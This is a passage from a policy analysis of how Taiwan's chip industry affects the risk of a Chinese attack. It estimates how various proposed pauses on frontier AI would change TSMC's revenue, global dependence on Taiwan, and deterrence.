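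How much this counts against the shield depends on the total number of wars. Suppose that without a shield, 10 games in 100 end in war early and 10 end in war late. If a shield changes this to 5 early and 15 late, it has delayed some wars without making war more likely overall, and the delay is valuable if politics might improve. If it changes this to 5 early and 25 late, it has made war more likely overall. Harris's summary of the result fits either pattern.

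People may also act differently in a game than their questionnaire answers suggest. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared the original SIGNAL game with a survey experiment on whether a certain kind of nuclear weapon makes escalation more likely. The survey suggested that it does, but the effect was weaker in the game. The same could be true of chips, which is a reason for caution about both Harris's result and the survey experiments in which chip production raised Americans' support for defending a country.

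### Controlling the shipments without touching the factories

A quarantine could give China much of what it might want from the chip industry without a battle over the fabs. Eyck Freymann, a Hoover fellow at Stanford University who wrote *Defending Taiwan* (2026), thinks Xi Jinping would rather coerce Taiwan into giving in than invade it. In his scenario, China takes control of traffic in and out of Taiwan and can then decide who receives chips, while TSMC's engineers keep making them. In a Rest of World interview published in May 2026, *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, Freymann said that the shock from a serious disruption "would dwarf anything we've seen in the postwar period". China would have a great deal of bargaining power if it could cause such a shock or spare selected countries from it.

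China would also have a legal argument. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out that a blockade, unlike a quarantine, is an act of war under international law. Beijing could say it was enforcing Chinese law on Chinese territory, and Swift mentioned rules on chipmaking or chip exports as a possible pretext. At the same event, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities doubted that many countries would join a coalition against a blockade, since sending ships on a longer route might not threaten their vital interests.

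Collins and Erickson (2023) imagined in *Silicon Hegemon* how such pressure might end in a sale. In May 2027, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan and orders ships and aircraft to stop at Chinese ports and airports for inspection. Xi telephones the main suppliers and customers of Taiwan's chipmakers and promises safe passage for their deliveries and for the coal and gas used by the power stations that supply the fabs. Everyone else's trade all but stops because insurers warn shipping companies away. By August, food and fuel are running low, and TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion.

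Two Chinese state-backed bodies then offer to buy 51 per cent of TSMC. At the lower valuation, the stake would cost about $153 billion instead of $357 billion. Beijing will guarantee safe passage to the island if TSMC and the Taiwanese government accept, but the exercises may go on for months if they refuse.

The phone calls at the start of this scenario are meant to weaken the silicon shield, since a protector whose chips keep arriving doesn't need to fight for them. Washington would have to fire the first shot, against inspectors who were letting American orders through. Once in control, China could exploit other countries' dependence on Taiwan's chips by rewarding some with supplies and threatening others. Collins and Erickson think it might keep selling to American companies to strengthen the people in Washington who want a compromise.

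Collins and Erickson call the takeover a low-probability event and describe several ways it could fail. TSMC would still depend on its foreign suppliers, and its employees might refuse to work for Beijing or do their jobs just badly enough to ruin the output. American investors owned 41 per cent of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei, and American authorities could try to invalidate sales made under military pressure. Taiwan's government could also give itself a "golden share" with a veto over any takeover.

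The CSIS games add two more problems for China. First, when Taiwan was willing to use its navy and air force against the inspectors, it destroyed most of them, and Beijing then had to back down or start a real war. Second, China would put pressure on Taiwan by restricting fuel, but the fabs need steady power. Beijing could try to supply the fabs while the rest of the island went short, as in Collins and Erickson's scenario, but Taiwan's government would still control the grid and could switch the fabs off. The RAND players faced a similar problem when Taiwan stopped the exports itself.

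A quarantine probably wouldn't give China reliable control of the chips for long if Taiwan resisted, but China might not need that control. A few weeks in which foreign governments received their chips and waited to see what happened could be enough to persuade Taipei that nobody would come to its aid.

### Whether the AI race makes Taiwan a target

Most of the scenarios above don depend on the chips being used for AI, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that AI gives China an additional reason to attack. They base this on the denial motive. Export controls already keep many of Taiwan's AI chips from China, so stopping the fabs would mainly slow American AI. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might see an attack as a way to both achieve unification and level the competition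 in AI.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that cutting off Taiwan will do less damage once TSMC's American plants can meet more of U.S. demand without the island's help, which the two do not expect before 2030. Beijing would therefore have a reason to attack before the plants reach that point. This is the logic of preventive war, and the time limit comes from an American policy meant to reduce the danger.

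They do not claim that this is China's main motive, and write that political considerations will "undoubtedly" matter most to Beijing. They also list reasons why Xi may not want to take the risk soon, including a weak economy and doubts about the army after its corruption scandals. It is unclear whether he expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks) any time soon. Chinese policy has focused more on applying AI in fields such as robotics.

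AI could tip Chinese leaders towards war only if they believed that AI will be decisive, that China is losing the AI race, and that a war would improve China's position. In 2026 they showed little sign of panic about losing the race. Beijing left hundreds of thousands of American-approved Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong, which a government that thought it was running out of time would be unlikely to do. That decision also suggests that fear of losing such chips would not deter Beijing from war. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The real gap is probably larger, because American labs have stronger models that they have not released.

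*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a widely read work by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discusses Taiwan more briefly. They predict that rival powers will deter each other from seizing control of advanced AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They see reliance on Taiwan as a weakness in the American supply of AI chips and recommend making more chips in the United States. Their main idea also gives a reason to doubt that Beijing would invade Taiwan over AI. If China can slow a dangerous American project by sabotage, that would be easier and quicker than a war, which could cut off new chips but would leave every existing data centre running.

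*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, narrates an AI race month by month. China steals a leading American model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. China does not invade in either ending, and the two governments end their rivalry with a deal. The scenario illustrates how a dispute over AI could turn into a military crisis near the island even if neither side had planned one. But its writers chose every event, so the absence of an invasion reflects only their judgement that other paths were more plausible.

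### What a war would cost China's own AI companies

The argument that China could win the AI race by stopping Taiwan's fabs depends on Chinese chip production surviving the war. Chinese fabs use many machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and the manufacturers could stop sending spare parts and engineers. Cancian notes that foreign-invested companies account for a quarter of China's high-tech exports and probably could not keep operating if the United States intervened. China could also lose the Taiwanese phone and laptop processors it still buys.

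An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose American companies own 10 million AI accelerators and buy 5 million more each year, all from Taiwan. Chinese companies own 2 million and get another million a year from Chinese fabs. Two years later, the totals would be:

| | American accelerators | Chinese accelerators | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 20 million | 4 million | 5 to 1 |
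| War stops only American supply | 10 million | 4 million | 2.5 to 1 |
| War also halves Chinese production | 10 million | 3 million | 3.3 to 1 |
| War stops both | 10 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 |

If the war stops both countries' production, China ends up as far behind in relative terms as it would have been in peacetime. Even in its best case, it has fewer than half as many accelerators as the United States after two years. The example leaves out worn-out chips, attacks on data centres and the possibility that either government would commandeer civilian computers, any of which could change the ratio.

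Beijing might instead aim to keep American companies from reaching a dangerous level of AI. If it feared they would get there with 15 million accelerators, stopping them at 10 million would prevent that, whatever happened to Chinese companies. The denial motive is therefore strongest in a leader who fears a particular breakthrough, and much weaker in one who wants China to lead in AI over the long run. Chinese investment in AI looks more like the work of a leader with the long-run goal, but leaders can change their minds quickly if they are frightened.

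### Forecasts of an invasion or blockade

Some American officers have given dates for a possible war over Taiwan. In March 2021 Admiral Phil Davidson, then head of American forces in the region, told Congress that the threat of an invasion would be manifest "in the next six years", a period that ends in March 2027. In January 2023 General Mike Minihan wrote in a leaked memo that his gut told him the United States would fight China in 2025, but no such war occurred. American intelligence officials have said that Xi told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but William Burns, then director of the CIA, stressed that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. American intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that China's leaders did not then plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification.

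Surveys of experts produce higher numbers because they usually cover longer periods. In a late-2024 survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, 65 per cent of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share who thought an attack more likely than not, rather than their estimate of its probability. If every respondent had put the probability at 55 per cent, all of them could have said they expected an attack.

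CSIS asked 35 Taiwanese and 52 American experts what China would do if it decided to force unification within five years, and published the survey in 2024. Cancian reports that 89 per cent of the Taiwanese experts and 64 per cent of the Americans thought a blockade was likely. The question assumed that China had decided to use force, so the answers are about which method it would choose. They help to explain why researchers have since paid more attention to blockades and quarantines.

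Experts' expectations of war, as measured by the Atlantic Council, fit political events somewhat better than AI news. The council's figure was 70 per cent in late 2022, a few months after China's large exercises around Taiwan. It fell to about 50 per cent in late 2023, when it should have risen if the AI race were driving expectations, because AI took off commercially that year and Washington tightened its export controls. The figure rose again in 2024, when AI investment was still growing, but Taiwan also had a new president whom Beijing disliked and China held two more large exercises. This pattern rests on only three surveys, and the council did not ask the same people each time.

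Prediction market prices are hard to interpret when an event is unlikely, even though they change by the minute and so ought to be a better test. On sites such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if China invades by a certain date, and the price roughly estimates the probability. If a one-year contract costs four cents, a trader who is certain that China will not invade has to tie up 96 cents for a year to earn those four. A savings account might pay about as much, so few people will bother to push the price closer to zero. And if a breakthrough in American AI raised the true risk by a tenth, from 4 to 4.4 per cent, the price should rise by less than half a cent, which is less than a single large order could move it.

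A contract covering the next ten years would be more useful for Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, since the danger they describe builds up over several years, but traders would have to wait even longer for their money. A jump in price after AI news could also have more than one cause, because the same announcement can bring new export controls or a diplomatic quarrel.

Many China specialists would not expect AI news to change a good forecast of a Chinese attack on Taiwan much. Lonnie Henley, a former American defence intelligence officer for East Asia, believes China will not attack while its leaders think peaceful unification is still possible, but will attack despite enormous losses if they decide it is not. He thinks they judge this by watching politics in Taipei and Washington.

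## Estimating what a pause would do to dependence and deterrence

No published study seems to have estimated what a frontier AI pause would do to Taiwan's security, so any estimate must be inferred from the wording of proposals, TSMC's accounts and research on how AI companies use their chips. The effect depends heavily on the kind of pause, because some proposals would barely affect chip orders while others would end a large part of them.

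### What existing proposals would do to chips

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with methods like today's would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. The treaty would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds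 each year, so a cap on training alone would soon stop working.

The treaty would restrict chips much less. Companies could keep their accelerators, buy new ones and go on running existing models. Governments would track new chips from the factory, and anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the world's AI chips and the supply chain behind them, after which a cheating country might have needed a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Decommissioning would also have ended TSMC's accelerator business, most of which would survive under the treaty.

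Taiwan's legal status causes a problem separate from the size of the chip market. Under the draft treaty, only members may own AI chips or the means to make them, and export controls would keep chipmaking equipment from everyone else. But China opposes Taiwan's joining treaties as a state, and it would hold one of the two founding seats on the treaty's council, with a veto. If Taiwan were left out, a literal reading of the draft would bar it from running its best fabs. The coalition would presumably find a way around this, since it could hardly count the world's new AI chips without access to TSMC. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a precedent, having inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades although Taiwan is not a member.

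In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that the United States and China negotiate an agreement with any other country that hosts advanced chipmaking. That seems to include Taiwan, if the others accept it as a country. The resulting agency would oversee the running of AI models as well as their training, and could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved. This would put more chip orders at risk than MIRI's draft does.

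Members of the US Congress have proposed limits on AI that would apply to American companies first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets rules. Sanders and Casar's official outline, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, contains no cap on chips or data centres, but the bill would make export controls and international agreements part of American policy against superintelligence abroad.

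Sanders had introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 that comes closer to a freeze on capacity. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would also ban exports of AI chips to some countries, according to his Senate office's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Owners could presumably still put newer chips into existing data centres. Neither bill has become law.

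The mildest proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A limit on capability need not reduce chip orders, because a company that had to wait before releasing a smarter model could still want more chips to serve the models it was allowed to sell.

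### How much demand each form of pause would remove

A pause would cut TSMC's revenue by roughly the share that comes from AI accelerators multiplied by the share of accelerator demand that the pause removes.

Accelerators made up a mid-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2024, according to TrendForce, and probably make up between 20 and 40 per cent now. It is worth estimating the effects of a pause at both ends of that range.

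The best source on how much demand a pause would remove is the research organisation Epoch AI, which measures computing power in units of one H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and xAI (now SpaceXAI) that add up to about 6.1 million units at the end of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total in operation at around 16 million units, or 12 million if new chips took longer to install. On those numbers, the five leading labs used between 38 and 51 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, video generation and the systems that choose what people see on social media, and a pause on frontier AI might not affect most of that.

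TSMC sells new chips, however, so the labs' share of purchases matters more than their share of installed capacity. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling each year, while the world total has been tripling. If all five labs quadrupled theirs in 2026, they would take about 57 per cent of the capacity added that year. The estimates below use a low case of 40 per cent and a high case of 60 per cent.

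Only part of this goes into making new models. OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and development and serving its users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes on experiments, generating training data, and training models that are never released.

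A cap that stopped only the final training runs would remove 2 per cent of accelerator demand in the low case (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1) and about 7 per cent in the high case (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23). A pause that also ended the labs' experiments would remove all of their research and development, which is 20 to 30 per cent of demand.

A freeze on total capacity needs a different calculation, because owners would still replace old chips. The biggest data centre owners have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. If chip orders have grown at that rate and chips last five years, owners in the first year of a freeze would replace chips bought when orders were an eighth of today's level. In the fifth year, they would replace a full year of orders at today's level. Replacements would average about 45 per cent of current orders over the five years, so a freeze on the number of chips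 would remove about 55 per cent of demand. A freeze on computing power would remove about 88 per cent, because AI chips have been getting roughly 30 per cent more cost-effective each year and owners would need fewer of them.

| Form of pause | Accelerator demand removed | Fall in TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on final training runs | 2–7% | 0.4–3% |
| Cap on training and a ban on frontier research | 20–30% | 4–12% |
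| Freeze on total capacity (five-year average) | 55–88% | 11–35% |
| Halt to making accelerators | 100% | 20–40% |

The low end of each range combines the low guesses for demand and for accelerators' share of revenue, and the high end combines the high guesses. MIRI's draft belongs in the row with the research ban.

The true figures could be lower, particularly for the milder forms of a pause. Labs have so far not had enough chips for either research or serving customers, so they could move idle research chips to serving customers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. TSMC could also win back some other customers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, blamed weak demand for consumer electronics partly on the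 rising price of components. AI companies have been bidding for some of the same components, above all memory, so phones and laptops might become cheaper if they stopped bidding.

The losses could also be higher. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect better models, and some would lose interest if the models stopped improving. A limit as low as 10²⁴ operations would stop work at many developers outside the top five. If research took up half of all accelerator use everywhere and all that research ended, TSMC could lose 20 per cent of its revenue instead of 12. The table also leaves out the network chips and ordinary processors that sit beside accelerators, and a freeze or a halt would reduce orders for those too.

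Even the worst case in the table would leave TSMC a very large company. Its forecast of 44 per cent growth implies revenue of about $176 billion in 2026. Losing 40 per cent would leave roughly $105 billion, less than its 2025 revenue but more than its 2024 revenue, and in 2024 people already considered it indispensable to the world.

### Why dependence would not fall in step with sales

Phones, cars, weapons and existing AI services would still need advanced chips during a pause, and the pause would not create new suppliers.

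Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and nearly all of it would be pointless without accelerators from Taiwan. Rhodium Group estimated in 2022, before most of the AI boom, that companies relying on Taiwan's chips could lose $1.6 trillion in revenue a year. Adding the two gives a rough total of $2.6 trillion a year at risk, and a halt to making accelerators would remove about 38 per cent of it. Bloomberg Economics used a wider measure, the nearly $6 trillion of output from all industries that use the chips directly. If that figure replaces Rhodium's, a halt would remove only about a seventh of the total.

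Dependence might fall about as much as TSMC's sales on one measure and much less on another. A cap on final training runs would reduce it by less than 3 per cent on either measure.

Both measures probably overstate the effect of a halt because they count a dollar of lost data centre spending the same as a dollar of lost car production, even though existing data centres would keep running.

At present, losing access to Taiwan's chips would stop AI companies from growing. Under a freeze on capacity, they could not grow anyway, but they would need a steady supply of replacement chips to avoid shrinking. Each accelerator from Taiwan would matter more to existing services, although companies would buy far fewer of them and a shortage would take years to disrupt those services.

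Spare capacity elsewhere would weaken Taiwan's position by making chip buyers less dependent on it. Without AI orders, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American fabs would have room for other customers. A phone maker could then move a design to another company's process, though the move would still take years.

### What would happen to the factories

A severe pause would affect TSMC's packaging plants before its fabs. The fabs that make accelerators can also make phone processors, but the CoWoS lines that join accelerators to their memory have few other customers. Nearly all of those lines are in Taiwan.

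Closing a working fab saves little, because most of the cost is in machines that TSMC has already bought. During a pause, TSMC would probably run all its fabs at a lower rate. Cancelling fabs it had not started would be much easier, and on cost alone it would cancel the foreign ones first. When TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion in July, an analyst asked when the new plants would open. Wei replied that the schedule "will depend on the market situation". The additional $100 billion is meant to fund four or more plants, including fabs for 2-nanometre chips and later generations. Those fabs would do the most to reduce American dependence on Taiwan.

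TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity this year, up from the $40.9 billion that TSMC (2026) reported for 2025. It can cut back quickly, but some projects are too far along to stop. The second Arizona fab is finished and TSMC is installing the machines, according to 张. Even during a pause, the fab would probably open in 2027 and make more phone chips than planned.

Washington could object to any cuts in Arizona and back its objection with tariffs. It also wants American fabs to make chips for phones, cars and weapons. But a pause would make it easier to reach the Trump administration's target of meeting 40 per cent of demand for advanced chips at home. If Arizona met 10 per cent of demand and demand then fell by two-fifths, the same output would meet 17 per cent, so a future administration could build less and still report progress towards the target.

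If the later Arizona fabs never opened, the United States would depend on Taiwan for the newest chips well into the 2030s. That would preserve the American stake in defending Taiwan for longer than under current plans. It would also delay the point at which American plants could meet the country's needs without Taiwan, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear could tempt Beijing to attack early.

### Taxes and the defence budget

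Lower sales would reduce TSMC's profits by a larger percentage than its revenue, because the cost of its fabs hardly changes with the number of chips they make. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating costs were about 41 per cent of its revenue. If those costs stayed the same, a 20 per cent fall in revenue would reduce operating profit by a third, and a 40 per cent fall would reduce it by two-thirds.

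TSMC will probably owe about NT$600 billion in tax for 2026. A halt to making accelerators could therefore cost Taiwan as much as NT$200–400 billion a year in tax revenue, or one-fifth to two-fifths of its planned defence spending for 2026. Server assemblers and other suppliers would also pay less tax. A cap on final training runs would cost at most about NT$30 billion.

The defence budget need not fall by the same amount. Taiwan's government has little debt by the standards of rich countries and could borrow for several years. It also drew up the 2026 budget in the summer of 2025, before companies had earned most of this year's profits, so it was not counting on them. Later budgets are at greater risk. President Lai wants to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of the economy by 2030, and a recession would reduce both the sum that target represents and the money available to meet it.

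A pause could increase political will to spend more on defence if McCallion is right that faith in the shield has kept defence spending low, but voters would be making that decision while the economy was weak.

### The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026

Financial markets have already shown how fast expectations about AI can change. On 15 October 2026 TSMC reported strong results and raised its sales forecast, but its shares fell (Deutscher 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*). By the end of November the PHLX index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value in two months, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

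That last worry shows on a small scale how a pause could affect markets before it began. No law had passed, but the possibility of one was enough to concern shareholders in chip companies. A government that began serious talks on a freeze could expect share prices to fall months or years before it issued any order, and TSMC might cut its building plans during the talks.

TSMC's orders did not fall with its shares. It forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, about 6 per cent more than analysts had expected. It was confident partly because it had sent staff to American data centres to check on construction and electricity supply.

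The share prices are a poor measure of deterrence. A blockade at the end of November would have stopped the same wafers, for the same customers, as a blockade at the beginning of October. Share prices reflect investors' guesses about future profits as well as the risk of war, so a fall could mean that investors see less demand for AI or more danger from China.

Share prices matter in one respect, because Addison's original argument relied partly on the trillions that a war would wipe off technology shares. If a pause had already erased some of that value, American shareholders would have less left to lose, and perhaps slightly less reason to demand that a president protect Taiwan.

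### What each form of pause would do to the reasons for war

A pause can weaken China's motive to deny Americans Taiwan's chips without TSMC losing much business, because that motive depends mainly on what Chinese leaders fear Americans will do with the chips. The effect on China's motives therefore can't be reliably estimated from the effect on orders.

| Form of pause | Prize motive | Denial motive | China's own losses | Protector's stake |
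|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap, with or without a research ban | Little change | Falls a lot if Beijing trusts the inspections | Little change, or a rise | Small fall |
| Freeze on capacity | Falls | Falls, unless it locks in an American lead | Small fall | Moderate fall |
| Halt to making accelerators | Falls | Almost disappears for AI | Small fall | Largest fall |
| American-only pause | Little change | Falls | Little change | Small to moderate fall |

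A training cap looks best for Taiwan. A Chinese leader who feared that American companies were about to build a decisive AI system would no longer need to stop the fabs, because the agreement would already prevent that system from being built. The United States would still need Taiwan's chips for phones, cars and AI services, so it would have almost as much at stake there as before. Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis* argues that the AI race and the military tension around the island accelerate each other. A cap would slow the race without ending the chip trade.

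A weakness of a training cap is that it would let companies keep acquiring chips. If American companies kept tripling their computing power every year and used it only to serve customers, they could still break the agreement and train a very large model at short notice. Beijing would therefore still have some reason to want the supply cut. MIRI's inspectors are supposed to address this risk, but they could only warn of such a training run, not remove the chips.

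MIRI's draft agreement could even increase what China would lose in a war. Its export controls are aimed at countries outside the agreement, so by joining, China might gain legal access to accelerators it cannot buy freely today. Copeland's theory implies that this would make war less likely, because Chinese leaders could expect more trade. The effect may be limited, since Beijing has been turning away Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell.

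The effect of a freeze is harder to judge because it depends heavily on the terms. If every country had to stay at its present level, the United States would keep several times as much computing power as China, and China could not catch up in peacetime while the agreement lasted. But if a war cut off replacement chips from Taiwan, the American stock would slowly shrink while China kept replacing its chips from domestic fabs. This would give China an incentive to start such a war. Equal limits for both countries would remove that incentive, but American companies would have to switch off most of their machines, and Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that.

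A halt would do the most to reduce both China's gain from attacking and the American interest in defending Taiwan. China would have no new American accelerators to cut off and a less valuable industry to capture. Whether that helps Taiwan depends on how much of the American interest in the island is about chips. Suppose chips account for a fifth of it, and a halt reduces dependence by 38 per cent. The chance that the United States would fight might then fall from 50 to 46 per cent. In the invented example of China's gain from attacking, Taiwan stayed safer unless that chance fell below 36 per cent. If chips account for half of the American interest, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, which removes most of the 14-point margin.

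An American-only pause, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, would also calm Beijing if it feared American AI. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months. China would then have good reason to wait, but Americans might start to fear Chinese AI and tighten export controls, the kind of signal Copeland warned against.

### When Taiwan would be safer, and when it would not

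The negotiations over a pause could hurt Taiwan more than lower demand for chips, which the demand estimates suggest is probably not the main danger. MIRI's draft gives China a veto over the agreement, so Washington would need Beijing's consent to start the pause and its cooperation every year afterwards. The United States has held up arms sales to Taiwan before to get Chinese help on other matters. Beijing would know that a president who believed the pause was preventing human extinction would find it very hard to risk the pause for a shipment of missiles.

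The same fact can protect Taiwan. An attack would almost certainly end the agreement and restart the race, so a Chinese government that feared superintelligence would have a new reason to leave the island alone. Which effect is stronger depends on which government wants the pause more. If Washington does, Taiwan is likely to be less secure.

A pause would probably make Taiwan safer if it bound both China and the United States, both could verify it, it left the ordinary chip trade alone, and Washington had not made concessions over Taiwan to get it. This also assumes that Beijing had a denial motive before the pause, meaning a reason to attack Taiwan in order to slow American AI. If it had none, a pause would bring Taiwan little benefit, and even a small loss of American interest in the island would leave Taiwan worse off.

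A pause that suddenly ended most accelerator orders would make Taiwan less safe, because Taiwan would lose tax revenue and some American interest at the same time. Taiwan would also be less safe if the pause restricted China but not American companies, or if it preserved a large American lead that Beijing would not accept.

The most dangerous case may be a pause that works for a few years and then collapses. Scher and colleagues expect that even an agreement between the United States and China would fail within about two years unless someone enforced it in other countries too, because one of them would catch up. During those years TSMC would have cancelled fabs in Arizona and perhaps in Taiwan. China, which treats making its own chips as a national goal, would probably have kept building fabs. When the race restarted, American companies would all want accelerators from the remaining fabs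 in Taiwan at the same time, and new fabs would take years to build.

Chinese leaders' denial motive would then return in its strongest form. A sudden American sprint in AI would depend on Taiwan, while Chinese companies would need the island less than before. If Washington had also let arms deliveries fall behind schedule to preserve the agreement, Taiwan would enter the crisis with older weapons.

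Beijing and Washington would both anticipate some of these effects, so a pause that everyone expects to fail could cause trouble before it fails. Companies would stockpile accelerators for the day the pause ended, which would keep TSMC's orders up but make each government more suspicious of the other. A pause with a firm end date might have a similar effect in its last year. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on how to lift the limits in stages, and by paying TSMC to finish some of the fabs it would otherwise cancel.

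## Whether Taiwan would support limits on frontier AI

Taiwan's government would weigh tax revenue, jobs and relations with Washington as well as security, so it could oppose a pause that made the island safer or accept one that made it less safe. Neither the government nor any large Taiwanese party seems to have published a position on an international pause. The best clues are officials' statements on milder proposals, voters' views of the chip industry and Taiwan's existing commitments to the United States.

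### How the government answered calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Newtalk's *（影）《晶爆新頭殼》AI三巨頭齊呼「踩煞車」 中經院：擔憂並非毫無道理* (2026), he wanted companies to control how quickly their best models improve, to gain a year or two for safety work and outside testing, but did not ask them to stop training models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％* (張, 2026) reports that on the next trading day TSMC's American-listed shares fell 3.52 per cent and an index of chip shares fell nearly 6 per cent, though rising oil prices and bond yields also hurt the market that day.

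The closest thing Taiwan has to an official position on limiting frontier AI is its Cabinet's response on 17 September to calls for a slowdown. The Cabinet's spokeswoman, Li Hui-chih, said that AI development was still an important global trend and repeated a line the premier, Cho Jung-tai, often uses, that "computing power is national power". 謝 (2026) reported in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* that the government would keep building AI infrastructure and protect Taiwan's place in the supply chain. The economics ministry added that customer demand was still strong.

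Li also said that the government took AI governance seriously, but she did not say whether Amodei was right. The Cabinet had little reason to go further. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, and Xi was using a summit in New Delhi to promote a Chinese-led open-source AI network. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even Amodei conceded that the United States and China might be unable to agree on a verifiable limit. By endorsing the idea, Taipei would have contradicted Washington over a proposal that had little chance of success.

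Ministers don't seem to be preparing for a long fall in demand either. After AI shares fell sharply at the end of October, Yeh Chun-hsien, who heads the government's economic planning agency, said any effect on Taiwan would be brief because investors were mainly worried about software. He expected no trouble with hardware orders through the end of 2027, according to Newtalk's *AI變現疑慮 葉俊顯：台灣以硬體為主、即便衝擊也屬短暫* (2026). But Yeh was talking about nervous investors, and a treaty would stay in force after the market recovered.

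### What Taiwan's AI law covers

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026. It lists seven principles, including human autonomy, safety and accountability, and the government has given itself two years to write the rules on risk and data that follow from it. In July the digital ministry published a framework that divides AI risks into technical flaws, problems in operation, and effects on society and the environment, with 20 subcategories. Ministries are supposed to use it to review AI in their own fields (中央社, *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對*, 2026). The premier chairs a new national AI strategy committee, and the science council is drafting the country's first national AI guideline, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網. If Taiwan ever takes a position on a pause, it may come first from one of these two bodies.

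All of this concerns how Taiwanese organisations use AI, and none of it limits the computing power a developer may use. A training cap would have little effect on Taiwanese developers, since none of them trains frontier models. But the government wants "sovereign AI", a national capability that does not depend on foreign companies, and a strict treaty could interfere with that.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations and require developers to get approval above 10²². Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. By that estimate, if a Taiwanese ministry took an existing model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on 100 billion tokens of Taiwanese text, it would use about 4 × 10²² operations. That is far below the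 ban, but Taiwan would still need permission to train a model in its own languages, under a treaty over which China held a veto.

### Taiwanese who share the worry about AI

Chiang Tai-chin, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, told Newtalk that the AI leaders' fears were not unreasonable. He was struck by the speed of change and said that the energy needed to process one token had fallen from about 42,000 joules in 2014 to 0.4 joules in 2024.

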